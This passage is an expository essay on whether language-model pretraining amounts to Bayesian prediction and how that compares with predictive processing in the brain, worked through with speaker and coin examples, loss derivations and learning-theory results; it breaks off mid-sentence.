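# Language-model training as Bayesian prediction, compared with prediction-based learning in the brain

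## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text. Its developers feed it an enormous body of writing, and at each point the program assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to a family of neuroscientific theories called *predictive processing*, brains learn in a broadly similar way, by predicting what the senses will deliver and using the errors to correct their model of the surroundings. Both fields borrow from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. It is much less clear how far the resemblance goes, or whether "Bayesian" means the same thing in both cases.

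In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people are next-token predictors too, or more exactly next-sense-datum predictors. He called the way the brain learns a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token training.

Alexander distinguishes the processes that shape a mind from the thinking that goes on inside it. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, but a genome has no room for the vocabulary of a native language or the face of one's mother, so evolution supplied learning algorithms instead. Alexander considers predicting the senses the most powerful of these. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token training corresponds to sensory prediction. These processes produce the structures that a mind thinks with. A child learns addition partly because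 only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", yet an adult doing a sum just carries the one and has no sense of predicting anything. Alexander thinks the same is true of Claude. Researchers at Anthropic found that it works out where a line of text will break by rotating helical shapes in a six-dimensional space, which looks nothing like a table of word frequencies. He therefore compares calling such a system "just" a next-token predictor to calling a person "just" a survival-and-reproduction machine.

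This works well as a reply to the word "just", but it assumes the analogy, as a premise about the brain, rather than establishing it. Alexander also does not explain what he means by "not exact". Prediction could shape two systems that still learn from their errors in quite different ways and end up with different knowledge.

The language-model side of the comparison also has to be narrowed, because next-token training is only the first stage in making a commercial chatbot. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the column that prompted Alexander's essay, Kelsey Piper tested GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that had been through only this stage. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued the sentence in the style of a history textbook, with invented facts, and named nobody. Developers follow this stage with instruction tuning, which trains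 the model to do what a prompt asks, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers they prefer. Piper credits these later stages with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see. A reader objected under the column that tuning merely shifts the distribution of predictions and that nearly all the information is already in the first-stage model. The objection is fair about the output, since a tuned chatbot still produces one token at a time from a probability distribution. But the mathematical link between prediction and Bayes depends on scoring a model by how well it predicts human text, and reinforcement learning no longer does that, so the link applies to the first stage.

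### Guessing a speaker's home town

Suppose a listener hears a stranger talk and tries to guess the words as they come. The stranger is from Glasgow or from Leeds. Of the people this listener meets, a quarter come from Glasgow and three quarters from Leeds. When something small comes up, a Glaswegian says "wee" 60% of the time and "little" otherwise, and a person from Leeds says "wee" 10% of the time, whatever they said before. (The figures are invented, and there are no other towns.)

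Before the stranger has spoken, the listener's *prior* is 1/4 for Glasgow and 3/4 for Leeds. The chance of hearing "wee" is the average of the two towns' habits with those weights, 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225. Then the stranger says "wee". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each town by the probability that someone from there would have said it, and divides by 0.225 so that the results add up to one:

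P(Glasgow | "wee") = (0.25 × 0.6) / 0.225 = 2/3

This is the *posterior* probability of Glasgow. To forecast how the stranger will describe the next small thing, the listener averages again, using the posterior as weights: 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.433. The listener can do this without deciding where the stranger comes from. Statisticians call this forecast the *posterior predictive*. A *Bayesian predictor*, for a stated set of hypotheses and a stated prior, is any system whose forecasts equal the posterior predictive.

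The same forecast can be calculated without a posterior. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), a study of small networks on artificial data, defines the Bayesian predictor by the probability it gives to whole sequences, averaged over the prior. The forecast for a new token is then the probability of the sequence with that token added, divided by the probability of the sequence without it. Two "wee"s in a row have probability 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0975, and dividing this by 0.225, the probability of one "wee", again gives 0.433. A system can therefore be a Bayesian predictor in its outputs even if nothing inside it resembles a list of towns with probabilities.

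Developers score forecasts by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came next. Base-2 logarithms give log loss in bits. The listener's log loss is 2.15 bits for the first "wee" and 1.21 bits for the second, which was less surprising. Next-token training reduces the average log loss over a body of text.

Minimizing the loss is the same as making the training text as probable as possible, because logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. Next-token training is therefore a search for *maximum likelihood*, the single parameter setting under which the observed data are most probable. A listener who chose between towns this way would settle on Glasgow after one "wee", because the word has probability 0.6 there and 0.1 elsewhere. Ignoring how few Glaswegians there are, the listener would then forecast the next "wee" at 0.6. If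 the assumptions about the towns hold, the right figure is 0.433, and the overconfident forecast adds an average of about 0.08 bits of loss per guess. This expected extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler).

### Weights, context and world models

A language model can hold information in two places. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its *context* is the text it is currently processing. For example, the weights can store the fact that Glaswegians say "wee", while the context can show that a particular speaker has said it twice. When earlier text changes a model's predictions without changing its weights, researchers call this *in-context learning*.

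In Feder and Urbanke's artificial data, every sequence comes from a source with freshly drawn parameters. A network can therefore learn from training only what the sequences share, which is the family of sources and the prior over them. It has to infer the parameters of a new sequence from the sequence itself. Likewise, a network trained on thousands of transcripts would learn which towns there are, how people talk in each and how common speakers from each town are. It would have to infer where the next stranger grew up from the stranger's own words.

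Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that accurate next-token prediction requires implicit inferences about the events the words describe, as well as about which words go together. This is the usual reason for expecting a *world model*, meaning internal states that track the hidden causes of the input and support prediction from them. Alexander expects one in both brains and language models, reasoning that the best way to predict the sights and sounds of a tiger is to know things about tigers. In the home-town example, the hidden cause is the speaker's town, and a network would have a very small world model if some internal state varied with the town and shifted the forecasts for "wee", "aye" and the names of football clubs together.

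Good predictions do not prove that such a state exists. Ku and colleagues discuss predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the earlier tokens that keep everything relevant to the next one. They note that for some data the posterior over hypotheses is such a summary. With two towns and two words, a count of "wee" and "little" is one too. Both summaries support exactly the same predictions, so only examining the inside of the network or testing it on a new word could distinguish them.

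### Three meanings of "converges to Bayesian prediction"

The claim that next-token training leads to Bayesian prediction runs together at least three statements. They differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that a predictor is *Bayesian at the optimum*. The Bayesian predictor that knows the family and the prior has the lowest expected log loss of any predictor that sees the same tokens. Feder and Urbanke call it informed Bayes and describe it as the unique minimiser of the training loss. This result follows from the scoring rule, whether or not anyone trains a network, but it requires the test cases to come from the prior. If the listener moved to Glasgow and met only locals, a rule that always forecast "wee" at 0.6 would beat the Bayesian predictor, which would keep giving some weight to Leeds for a while. Feder and Urbanke therefore allow that a trained network can score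 better than informed Bayes in tests where they fix some of a source's parameters by hand.

A far stronger claim is that the procedure is *Bayesian in training*. Here the hypotheses are settings of the model's weights, not towns. A Bayesian trainer would start with a prior over every possible setting, update the probability of each one after each batch of text, and predict with the probability-weighted average. Ordinary training keeps a single setting and adjusts it slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. It might still approximate the Bayesian procedure in some respects, but that is a claim about the algorithm and does not follow from any fact about the best possible score.

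Finally, the finished model may be *Bayesian in context*, meaning that its weights stay fixed while its forecasts change by the amounts Bayes' rule prescribes as it reads the text. After one "wee", the probability of another should rise from 0.225 to 0.433, and a rise to 0.3 or 0.6 would count against the claim. Experimenters who built the source can check this to a fraction of a bit. Feder and Urbanke list earlier results that connect in-context learning with Bayesian inference. They remark that none of these results guarantees that a trained network reaches the Bayesian optimum, so they measure how far a network is from it.

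The measurement uses two quantities. *Regret* is a predictor's expected extra loss compared with a predictor that is given the source's parameters. The ideal listener's regret is about 0.17 bits on the first guess, because it doesn't know the town, and shrinks as words accumulate and the posterior settles on one town. The *gap to Bayes* is the network's regret minus the ideal listener's. Whether the network gets closer to the ideal listener depends instead on its size and training.

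None of the three statements implies the others. Maximum-likelihood training, which uses no probability distribution over weights, can find a single setting of the weights that makes the network update its forecasts about speakers as Bayes' rule would. Conversely, someone could compute an exact posterior over the weights of a network that sees only the previous word. The training would be fully Bayesian, but the resulting predictor could never accumulate evidence about a speaker's home town. And a network that is too small, or that stops training too soon, will miss the optimum even though one exists.

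### What a system computes, and how

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can analyse any information-processing system at three levels. The *computational* level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr's levels sort the questions one can ask about a single system, so they differ from Alexander's, which rank the processes that produce a mind and the structures those processes leave behind.

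Bayesian models belong to the computational level because they specify what an ideal reasoner would conclude from given data. Descriptions in terms of artificial neurons and connections belong to a lower level. A system can therefore be both a neural network and Bayesian, if the network's steps produce results close to the ideal solution. Human behaviour comes close to the Bayesian optimum in tasks as different as combining sensory cues and learning words, but Fink and Zednik caution in *Meeting in the Dark Room* that this does not imply that the brain applies Bayes' rule to probability distributions. One listener might keep updating the odds that the stranger is from Glasgow or Leeds while another recalls past acquaintances who talked like the stranger, and their guesses could be nearly the same.

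The ideal solution is still useful for studying a system that only roughly approximates it. Ku and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian analysis of next-token prediction, which implied that language models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Researchers who started from the model's circuitry would probably not have thought to look for this effect.

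Predictive processing can likewise be compared with next-token training by objective, algorithm or result. The counterpart of log loss is the prediction error that the brain supposedly reduces, or variational free energy, a bound on how improbable the input is under the brain's model. The best-known candidate for an algorithm is *predictive coding*. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* describes a version in which higher brain regions send predictions down, lower regions send errors back up, and the brain's current estimate changes in proportion to the error. Comparing results would mean checking whether the two finished systems make similar forecasts and have similar world models. Fink and Zednik observe that supporters of predictive coding tend to want answers at all of Marr's levels at once.

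That ambition makes it easy to confuse one level with another. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* calls predictive coding formally equivalent to Bayesian inference. *With or without you* (2017), a review of the evidence from neuroscience, disagrees. It describes predictive coding as an algorithmic motif that can serve several goals, including Bayesian inference, and says that Bayesian inference can also be done without it. *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2012) had already asked whether equating predictive brains with Bayesian brains was informal shorthand for something formally false. The review has the stronger case. By itself, a rule that adjusts one best estimate in proportion to the error doesn't record how uncertain the estimate is, and the listener in the example needed that record to arrive at 0.433.

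"Predictive coding" also refers to several algorithms. *A Review of Predictive Coding Algorithms* (Spratling) covers five, including one from signal processing and one that neuroscientists first applied to the retina. Choosing one algorithm still doesn't determine how it maps onto the brain. *Predictive coding IV* (Sprevak, 2021) describes two ways of grouping the same abstract network into layers and matching the layers to areas of cortex. In one, errors travel up the cortical hierarchy and predictions travel down, and in the other the directions are reversed. Testing Alexander's analogy against brain recordings therefore also tests an assumption about the brain's wiring.

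## Why the lowest log loss belongs to the Bayesian predictor

The weakest of the three claims, that a predictor is Bayesian at the optimum, has a short proof. Most of the proof is about forecasting in general, and it uses Bayes' rule only at the end.

### The derivation

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of "a wee dram" is the probability of "a", times that of "wee" after "a", times that of "dram" after "a wee". The log loss of a predictor q on a text is therefore the total of its losses on the separate tokens:

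−log q(x₁ … xₙ) = −log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This holds no matter how strongly the tokens depend on one another. A predictor that can give any forecast after any context therefore gets the lowest total log loss by giving the best forecast in each context separately.

Take a single context, and write p(a) for the true probability that token a comes next and q(a) for the forecast. The expected loss is −Σ p(a) log q(a), which is the same as

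−Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The left-hand sum is the *entropy* of the next token. People's next words are not fully predictable, so even a perfect forecaster incurs this loss, and no choice of q changes it. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. (The natural logarithm of y is at most y − 1, with equality only at y = 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which cannot exceed zero.) The true conditional distribution of the next token is therefore the unique best forecast in any context. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves the same lemma in two lines.

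To get from here to Bayes, one has to say where the sequences come from. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, suppose that someone picks a source θ with probability π(θ), and that this source then produces the whole sequence. In the home-town example, θ is the town. The predictor never learns which source it is dealing with, so its expected loss depends only on how probable each sequence x is overall:

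P(x) = Σ π(θ) P(x | θ)

As with the two "wee"s, the probability that token a comes next is P(x, a) / P(x). Writing out the numerator gives

P(a | x) = Σ [π(θ) P(x | θ) / P(x)] P(a | θ, x)

By Bayes' rule, the quantity in square brackets is the posterior probability of θ. The right-hand side is therefore the posterior predictive, which is the average of the sources' forecasts weighted by the posterior.

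### Two coins

Suppose the training data are runs of coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Half the runs come from coins that land heads 80% of the time and half from coins that land heads 20% of the time. A new coin has just landed heads twice (1, 1).

Among 10,000 training runs, about 3,200 of the 5,000 from 0.8 coins begin with 1, 1, and so do about 200 of the 5,000 from 0.2 coins. The posterior is therefore 3,200/3,400 = 16/17 for a 0.8 coin and 1/17 for a 0.2 coin. The next toss is heads in 80% of the 3,200 runs and 20% of the 200, which makes 2,600 out of 3,400:

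P(1 | 1, 1) = 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17 ≈ 0.765

A network could reach this number by matching how often heads follows 1, 1 in the training runs, without applying Bayes' rule. The runs that begin with 1, 1 already contain the two kinds of coin in their posterior proportions, which is why Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

Other forecasters would give different probabilities. Someone who considered every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely would use the rule (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) and forecast 0.75. A maximum-likelihood forecaster who allowed any bias would choose a coin that always lands heads, because that makes 1, 1 most probable. The same forecaster would choose 0.8 if restricted to the two coins that exist.

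| Forecaster | Forecast of heads after 1, 1 | Loss if heads (bits) | Loss if tails (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, two coins | 0.765 | 0.39 | 2.09 | 0.7871 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.7880 |
| Maximum likelihood, two coins | 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.7925 |
| Maximum likelihood, any bias | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

If the third toss is tails, the forecaster with the uniform prior does slightly better than the one with the right prior. The proof is about average loss, and on average the forecaster with the right prior does better here, by less than a thousandth of a bit. In tests by Feder and Urbanke, this advantage accumulated to 2.29 bits over 256 predictions, and two small transformers, one trained on each prior, differed by almost exactly as much.

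The infinite loss comes from fitting the coin's bias by maximum likelihood after only two tosses. Next-token training instead uses maximum likelihood to fit the network's weights to all the training runs at once. A network that was certain of heads after 1, 1 would give zero probability to every run that begins 1, 1, 0. The weights that make a very large collection of runs most probable give heads a probability of about 0.765 after 1, 1.

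### What it costs not to know the source

Adding up the KL divergences over a sequence gives an exact account of the losses. For any predictor q,

total expected loss of q − total expected loss of the Bayesian predictor = Σₜ E[KL(P(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))]

where E averages over contexts in proportion to how often they occur. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, write the same quantity as a single KL divergence between P and q over whole sequences, and the chain rule makes the two expressions equal. Because the sum weights each context by its frequency, a context that turns up once in a million sequences adds almost nothing to it. A network can have an excellent average loss and still forecast badly in unusual contexts.

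The same calculation applies to regret, the extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows the source. Jeon and colleagues show that the Bayesian predictor's total expected regret equals the *mutual information* between the source and the sequence, the number of bits the sequence reveals about its source. Someone who knows which coin is being tossed still has an average loss of 0.72 bits per toss, since even a 0.8 coin sometimes lands tails. The Bayesian predictor first forecasts 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit, so its regret on the first toss is 0.28 bits. Its expected regret falls to 0.18 bits on the second toss and 0.13 on the third. The total cannot exceed 1 bit, however long the run, because one bit is enough to identify which of two equally likely coins is being tossed.

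A related bound holds for every individual sequence as well as on average. P(x) is a sum that includes the term π(θ) P(x | θ) for the true source, so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms shows that the Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the source by at most log₂(1/π(θ)) bits. For the listener in the first example, the bound is 2 bits if the stranger is from Glasgow and 0.42 bits if the stranger is from Leeds, however long they talk. The bound is larger for a less likely source, but divided by the number of words it still shrinks towards zero as the conversation continues.

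The limiting case is *Solomonoff induction*, in which the hypotheses are all the programs a universal computer can run, and a program L bits long has prior weight 2^(−L). Ortega and colleagues motivate it with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The next number could be 29, because a fourth-degree polynomial fits all five terms, but a much shorter program continues the sequence with 5, so that continuation has far more prior weight. On any sequence that an L-bit program produces, the total excess loss is at most L bits. Nobody can compute these forecasts exactly. A language model's training text also comes from people, a much narrower family of sources than all possible programs.

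### Where the prior comes from

The prior here is how often each source appears in the training data, whereas textbooks usually present a prior as somebody's degrees of belief. Genewein and colleagues point out that choosing sources at random and training on their output amounts to sampling from a Bayesian mixture, whether or not the experimenter thinks of it that way. If 90% of the training runs came from 0.8 coins and the rest from 0.2 coins, the best forecast before any toss would be 0.74, instead of the 0.5 for an even split.

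Some researchers choose the mix deliberately. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced *prior-data fitted networks*, which train entirely on artificial data sets. The designer writes the prior as a procedure for generating data sets, and the network learns to predict a missing value in each data set from the rest of that data set.

Language-model developers don't explicitly specify a prior over sources. The nearest thing to one is the mix of authors, genres and subjects in the text they collect, which they change when they remove duplicates or add more computer code. Jeon and colleagues formalise this by treating each document as a task with its own hidden parameters, drawn from a distribution that all the documents share. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) conclude that a model's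 performance on one kind of text depends on every other kind in the training data. One of their toy sources has two disconnected parts, one about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka. How quickly a reader can tell which part a sentence belongs to depends on what the other part contains.

### Conditions

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, 2025) call the result well known and note that it leaves open whether any particular architecture can represent or learn the optimal predictor.

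The proof concerns expected loss on new sequences, so strictly it needs unlimited data. With 10,000 runs of 100 tosses, almost every run becomes unique well before its end. A large enough network could memorise the rest of each run and predict it with certainty, which would give it a lower training loss than the Bayesian predictor but a very high loss on new runs. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, call the error caused by limited data "estimation error" and expect it to fall in inverse proportion to the number of training data sets. Designers of prior-data fitted networks can reduce this error by generating as much data as they like, but the supply of human text for training language models is finite.

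Some setting of the weights must also produce the Bayesian forecasts. Müller and colleagues prove that the best setting matches the posterior predictive exactly if the model can represent it. Genewein and colleagues show that a model with no memory of earlier tokens cannot in general match the Bayesian predictor, whatever its capacity, and they extend the argument to models that look back over a fixed number of tokens. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) divides excess loss into information lost when a network summarises its context and errors in turning the summary into a forecast. If the summary kept only the latest toss, the log loss of the best possible forecast of the third toss would be about 0.05 bits higher, on average, than that of the best forecast from both earlier tosses. As the run grows, the difference approaches 0.18 bits per toss.

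Even when suitable parameters exist, training has to find them. Hülskamp and colleagues caution that the error from failing to do so, called optimisation error, need not shrink as networks grow or train for longer. Because the optimum is unique, any two networks that reached it would agree on every context that occurs in the training distribution. Their independently trained networks came close to the target but continued to disagree with one another as model size increased, and the remaining errors were concentrated in settings that are rare under the prior. This pattern is expected because the loss weights errors by frequency, so errors in rare settings add little to it.

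Finally, as the listener's move to Glasgow illustrated, the test sequences must come from the same mix as the training sequences. If the two-coin predictor is given a fair coin, it will spend most of a long run assigning nearly all its probability to the 0.8 coin or the 0.2 coin, depending on whether heads or tails is ahead. Its log loss will be about 1.32 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5. More tosses won't help, because the fair coin has a prior probability of zero. The proof still applies to the new mix, but the best predictor is now the one with that mix as its prior. Feder and Urbanke make a related argument about language models: if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, there is no Bayesian predictor of this kind to imitate, and the correspondence should fail.

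This last condition is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. Requests to a chatbot are not random draws from the web, and the web has changed since the developers collected their training text.

### Is the result a tautology?

A sceptic can object that the proof does not need Bayes' rule, because the best forecast is the true conditional probability whether or not anyone calls it Bayesian. Any distribution over texts can also be treated as a mixture with one source, "everything people write", whose prior probability is one and whose posterior probability never changes. In this trivial sense every optimal predictor is Bayesian, so calling it Bayesian adds no information.

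The sceptic is right about the mathematics, but the two-coin case also has a factual premise, that each run keeps the same coin throughout and that the coins come in equal numbers. Given that premise, the theorem requires a forecast of 0.765 after 1, 1, and a network that forecast 0.7 or 0.8 would have a higher expected loss. The premise also explains why a system with fixed weights should adapt to its context, since earlier tosses are evidence about which coin is in use. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that a sufficiently expressive network whose training fully converges adapts through its internal activity alone. Riechers and colleagues go further and call in-context learning a mathematically inevitable result of minimising the loss. For a source whose statistics do not change over time, the best predictor's average uncertainty about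 the next token can only fall or stay level as the context grows. It stays level when the context contains nothing to learn, as with a single coin of known bias. The argument does not cover tasks unlike anything in the training data.

A theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gives a deeper reply. A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering it never changes its probability. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter from a prior and then generated every item independently, given that parameter. The rule (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) contains neither a bias nor a prior, but it gives two heads and a tail the probability 1/12 in any order: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 for 1, 1, 0 and 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 for 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1. Order doesn't matter for longer runs either, so by the theorem the rule has a hidden prior, which is the uniform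 one.

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, build their account of language models on this theorem. They call their main observation tautological and credit it to de Finetti, but they draw a practical lesson from it. If a model's forecasts are exchangeable, they are enough to define a Bayesian model, and one can recover the uncertainty about the hidden parameter by having the model generate future observations. For example, after seeing 1, 1, the two-coin predictor can draw the next toss from its forecast, feed the result back in and continue for thousands of tosses. In 16 out of 17 such simulations, on average, the share of heads will settle near 0.8, and in the remaining one it will settle near 0.2. These proportions match the posterior weights, even if the predictor stores only counts. Ye and Namkoong use the example of a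 psychiatric interview, where simulating the answers to questions not yet asked takes the place of defining the patient's "mental state" as a variable.

This answers the sceptic wherever exchangeability holds, because the prior is then a property of the forecasts rather than a label someone has chosen. But the words in a sentence are not exchangeable, since "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different probabilities. Ye and Namkoong therefore apply the theorem only to larger units, such as documents or question-and-answer pairs, whose order may not matter. Even then, a transformer does not automatically ignore order, because it normally receives each token's position. Ye and Namkoong tried several ways to make it ignore order, and the most successful were changes to which earlier items the network could use.

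The optimality proof still holds for text where order matters, because it doesn't assume exchangeability. De Finetti's theorem does assume it, so it no longer guarantees a fixed hidden parameter. Riechers and colleagues use a more general notion, the *predictive state*. Two histories share a predictive state if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could follow. In one of their sources, the number of 1s between any two 0s is always even. After a 0, a predictor has to track whether the number of 1s since then is odd, because if it is, the next token must be another 1. This hidden state changes with each 1 under a fixed rule.

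Different assumptions about hidden states can also imply exactly the same probability for every text, so low loss alone cannot show that a language model performs Bayesian inference about authors, topics, or any other particular hidden state.

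## Whether gradient descent on the weights is Bayesian updating

At the end of training, a language model has one setting of its weights, where a Bayesian trainer would have a posterior over all of them. If w is a setting and D is the training text, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | D) = P(w) P(D | w) / P(D)

Nobody can average forecasts over this distribution exactly for a network with billions of weights. The optimality proof identifies the best forecaster but gives no procedure for reaching it from a finite amount of text.

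Statisticians have two standard ways of replacing the distribution with a single setting of the weights. Maximum likelihood picks the w that makes P(D | w) largest, while *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimation also uses the prior and picks the w that makes P(w) P(D | w) largest. Developers do something close to MAP when they penalise large weights, because a penalty on the sum of the squared weights has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

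MAP still uses only the peak of the posterior. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, MAP agrees with maximum likelihood, so after two heads both forecast another head with certainty, whereas averaging over the posterior gives a probability of 0.75. The peak also depends on the scale used for the bias. Expressing the same beliefs in terms of the log-odds of heads moves the peak to a bias of 0.75 but leaves the average forecast unchanged.

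With enough data, maximum likelihood and Bayesian averaging give nearly the same forecast for a coin. After 200 heads and 100 tails, maximum likelihood gives 0.6667 and the Bayesian average gives 0.6656. The two also converge in any *regular* model, meaning roughly one in which different parameter settings always give different forecasts and a small change to the parameters in any direction has a measurable effect. In such a model, the variance of the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and the influence of the prior fades. Language models train on trillions of tokens, but that doesn't guarantee the same agreement, because gradient descent may not reach the maximum and neural networks are not regular.

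### Updating a coin one toss at a time

A little algebra turns the uniform-prior forecast, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), into a rule for revising the estimate when the next toss comes in:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (n + 3)

Here n counts the earlier tosses. The difference in brackets is a prediction error, and the rule corrects the estimate by a fraction of it. Gradient descent on the squared error has exactly this form, with a *learning rate* chosen by the developer in place of 1/(n + 3). Similarly, in next-token training, the log loss moves each token's raw score, which the network converts into a probability, in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the forecast.

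The two rules therefore differ only in the size of the step. The table follows both from a starting estimate of 0.5.

| Tosses | Bayesian step, 1/(n + 3) | Constant step, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.667, 0.75, 0.6 | 0.667, 0.778, 0.519 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.667, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.667, 0.444, 0.630 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.333, 0.556, 0.704 |

The Bayesian rule ends at 0.6 whatever the order of the tosses, because each toss has a weight of 1/5 in the final estimate. With the constant step, the last toss has a weight of 9/27, the one before it 6/27 and the first 4/27. After ten more tosses, an outcome has less than 2% of its original weight. For a fair coin, the constant-step estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, however many tosses there are, while the Bayesian estimate is typically within 0.05 of 0.5 after a hundred tosses.

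The Bayesian step shrinks because n measures how much evidence the estimate is based on. An estimate of 0.5 might come from no tosses or from a thousand. A head on the next toss should raise it to 0.667 if there have been no tosses, but only to 0.5005 if there have been a thousand. A rule that stores only the estimate has to make the same update in both cases.

Forgetting old observations is correct when the quantity being estimated changes over time, because they become less relevant. If the quantity drifts in random Gaussian steps and the observations have Gaussian noise, the Bayesian step size settles at a constant. A constant learning rate therefore suits a source that keeps changing, an assumption that fits a shuffled collection of documents poorly.

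Developers lower the learning rate during training, which brings gradient descent closer to the Bayesian rule. But the training data quickly provides plenty of evidence about common words and hardly any about an obscure surname, so Bayesian updating would take small steps for the common words and large ones for the surname. A single learning-rate schedule shrinks both together, so if the surname first appears late in training, the step is already small. Popular optimisers such as Adam adjust the step for each weight separately, but they base it on the size of recent gradients, which is only loosely related to the amount of evidence.

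### Why neural networks are not regular

If two units in the same layer of a network are swapped, together with all their connections, the network's predictions stay the same. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the predictions. The best settings of the weights therefore form lines and surfaces, some of which cross.

For example, suppose a model with two weights, a and b, forecasts heads with log-odds a × b, and the coin is fair, so the correct log-odds are zero. The forecast is then correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these settings form a cross in the plane of a and b. At the centre of the cross, where both weights are zero, changing each by 0.1 changes the log-odds by only 0.01.

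*Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how the posterior behaves in such models. Its main quantity, the *learning coefficient* λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so one with two weights would have λ = 1, but the cross has λ = 1/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the Bayesian predictor's expected excess loss on new data as λ/n, so the two-weight model generalises about as well as a regular model with one weight. As n grows, the posterior also concentrates on the most degenerate of the perfect settings, here the centre of the cross.

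Each region of good settings has its own *local learning coefficient*, and *Patterning* (2026) describes a Bayesian preference for regions where it is small. To leading order, a region whose best setting has an average log loss L on the data receives posterior weight in proportion to

exp(−nL) × n^(−λ)

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a complicated one has λ = 50, but the complicated one's loss is lower by 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) per observation. The simple solution holds nearly all the posterior probability until about 43,000 observations. The complicated one's share then rises from 1% to 99% within roughly a thousand more.

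Real training can look like this. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers tend to learn simpler strategies that generalise early in training, and more complex ones that fit the training data better later. But gradient descent can also move in stages for reasons that don't involve a posterior, such as one slope being steeper than another or one solution being further away. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to staged training in transformers. *Math for AI safety* reports that Khan and Rue have derived gradient descent, along with many other optimisers, as an approximation of one Bayesian update rule. This gives only limited support to the Bayesian view, because an approximation that keeps only the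 best estimate loses the record of evidence that set the step size in the coin example.

Researchers now estimate local learning coefficients in trained language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does this by sampling weight settings near the trained one, with a penalty that keeps the samples close, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that such methods have given useful results in models of up to 100 million parameters. These methods describe the region where training ended, but because the penalty keeps the samples in that region, they can't show that Bayesian updating would have ended up there.

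### Gradient descent as a sampler

Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the data, so the steps are noisy. With a constant learning rate, the weights move towards a minimum of the loss and then keep bouncing around it. The spread of the weights around the minimum might match the spread of the posterior, which would be another way for SGD to approximate Bayesian inference.

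Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when it does. Take a single weight near a minimum where the loss has curvature A. Let C be the variance of the gradient from one example, S the batch size, N the number of training examples and ε the learning rate. The bouncing weight then has variance εC/(2SA), and the posterior has variance 1/(NA). The two are equal when

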